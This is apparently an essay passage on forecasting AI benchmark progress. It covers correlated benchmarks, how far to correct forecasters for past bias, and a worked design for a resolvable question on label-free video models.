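Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much. If the errors on n benchmarks all have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed figure), four benchmarks are worth 1.3 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.4. Results from a different year or a different subject, or about revenue instead of test scores, would add more.

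### Correcting for past errors

If forecasters have usually been too low, there is some support for raising their next forecast. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the intelligence tournament both overreacted and underreacted to news, but that underreaction was the bigger problem. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters in its 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress. In a later survey of its expert panel, the median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were still too low, so forecasters may not fully correct for this themselves.

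The direction of error varies by subject. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts were too low for AI and much too high for hydrogen and carbon removal. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. In both cases, a correction based on the errors in one subject would have made forecasts about the other less accurate.

On the four benchmarks in that survey with percentage scores, the outcomes were on average 6.5 points above the median forecasts. Someone who had known this in advance could have added 6.5 points to each forecast, but such corrections can fail even among similar benchmarks.

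| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 94.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 68.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 46.5% | 40.7% |

Adding a fixed number of points to the forecasts would have reduced the typical error only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The correction improves the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsens the other two by almost as much. A fixed correction is also too large near the top of a scale, and it puts the SWE-bench Verified forecast well above 87 per cent, the share of problems solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI tested.

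The direction of a forecaster's error can reverse within a year. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on most benchmarks. In January 2026, she expected the best METR horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. After Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours in February, she began to expect more than 100. Lowering her January forecast to account for her 2025 errors would have been reasonable at the time, but it would have made the forecast worse.

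How large should a correction be, then? A standard statistical answer is to apply only part of the past average error:

share to apply = b² / (b² + s² / n)

Here b is the typical size of the bias that lasts from year to year, s is the typical size of the other errors, and n is the number of independent results. Suppose b is 5 points and s is 12. With four independent results, the share is 41 per cent, so a forecaster whose forecasts were 20 points too low on average should add about 8 points. If the four results count as only 1.3 independent ones, the share is 18 per cent and the correction is less than 4 points.

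It helps to read the forecaster's reasons before correcting a forecast for past misses. If the forecaster has already raised the estimate because of those misses, as Cotra did to account for faster recent progress, correcting it again counts the same evidence twice. If one unexpected system caused most of the past error, as Minerva did on MATH in 2022, the correction assumes another jump of the same size. Widening the forecast's range is often safer than moving its central estimate, because large past misses are better evidence of overconfidence than of the direction of the next one.

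### A worked case

The claim "Video models will soon learn without labels" is typical of what researchers say in interviews, and it fails the clairvoyance test in several ways.

Read literally, the claim may already be true, since V-JEPA 2 learned from unlabelled video in 2025. Under the strictest reading it can hardly come true, because a program that names actions must be given the names at some point. The interesting reading is between these two: a model can learn so much from unlabelled video that it needs only a few labelled clips afterwards, and using labels in pretraining would not have helped it.

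To test this, an organiser could film 100 everyday actions, such as folding a towel, with ten labelled clips of each for training and 50 for testing. New clips matter because a model may already have seen any collection that is on the web. The question could then read:

> By 31 December 2028, will a publicly released video model, pretrained without human labels or captions and then trained on only the ten labelled clips of each action, correctly name the action in at least 70 per cent of the test clips?

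The terms should also state that the pretrained network stays fixed, that no part of it may come from a model trained on labels or captions, and that developers must disclose the training data. The organiser keeps the test clips private, stores copies in two places, runs the test on every eligible model and names an outside judge for disputes. The resolution then doesn't depend on a leaderboard or a company's announcement.

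A new test has no past scores, which is the problem Costa describes, but the organiser can partly solve it by running older models that are still available for download. In an invented example, the best label-free model from the end of 2024 scores 40 per cent and the best from the end of 2026 scores 52. Extending the trend for two more years gives 64 per cent, on either a straight line or the log-odds scale. If such two-year extrapolations have a standard error of 8 points, the simple rule gives about a 23 per cent chance of reaching 70.

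The person making the claim now has to give a probability too. Suppose they say 70 per cent.

| Outcome | Claimant's squared gap | Simple rule's squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| No | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The scores are only modest evidence for the winner, although they look decisive. The claimant's probability for Yes was about three times the rule's, and the rule's probability for No was about 2.6 times the claimant's. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should put about 75 per cent on the claimant after a Yes, or about 72 per cent on the rule after a No.

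A Yes result also wouldn't show that labels are unnecessary. In the gelato bet, a better network helped the label-free method reach its target, but the same network trained with labels stayed ahead. The organiser should also test the best models pretrained with labels or captions. For example, their lead over label-free models might be 15 points in 2024 and 10 in 2026, with the gap counted as closed at 2 points or less.

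| Score of 70% reached? | Gap closed? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good support for the claim: few labels are enough, and labels in pretraining add little |
| Yes | No | Video models improved, but labels or captions still help |
| No | Yes | Labels in pretraining add little, but ten clips per action are too few for either kind of model |
| No | No | The claim was wrong for this date; it could still come true later |

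The comparison is fairest between models of similar size. Otherwise the gap may close only because one company spent more on computing.

The result would be hardest to interpret if the best developers stopped disclosing their training data. Their models could not qualify, so the question would probably resolve No even if one of them had learned entirely without labels. The organiser can prepare for this by also testing models with undisclosed training data and publishing their scores separately. If one of those models reached 85 per cent while the best eligible model was at 60 per cent, the No would be evidence about disclosure, but very weak evidence about whether video models need labels.
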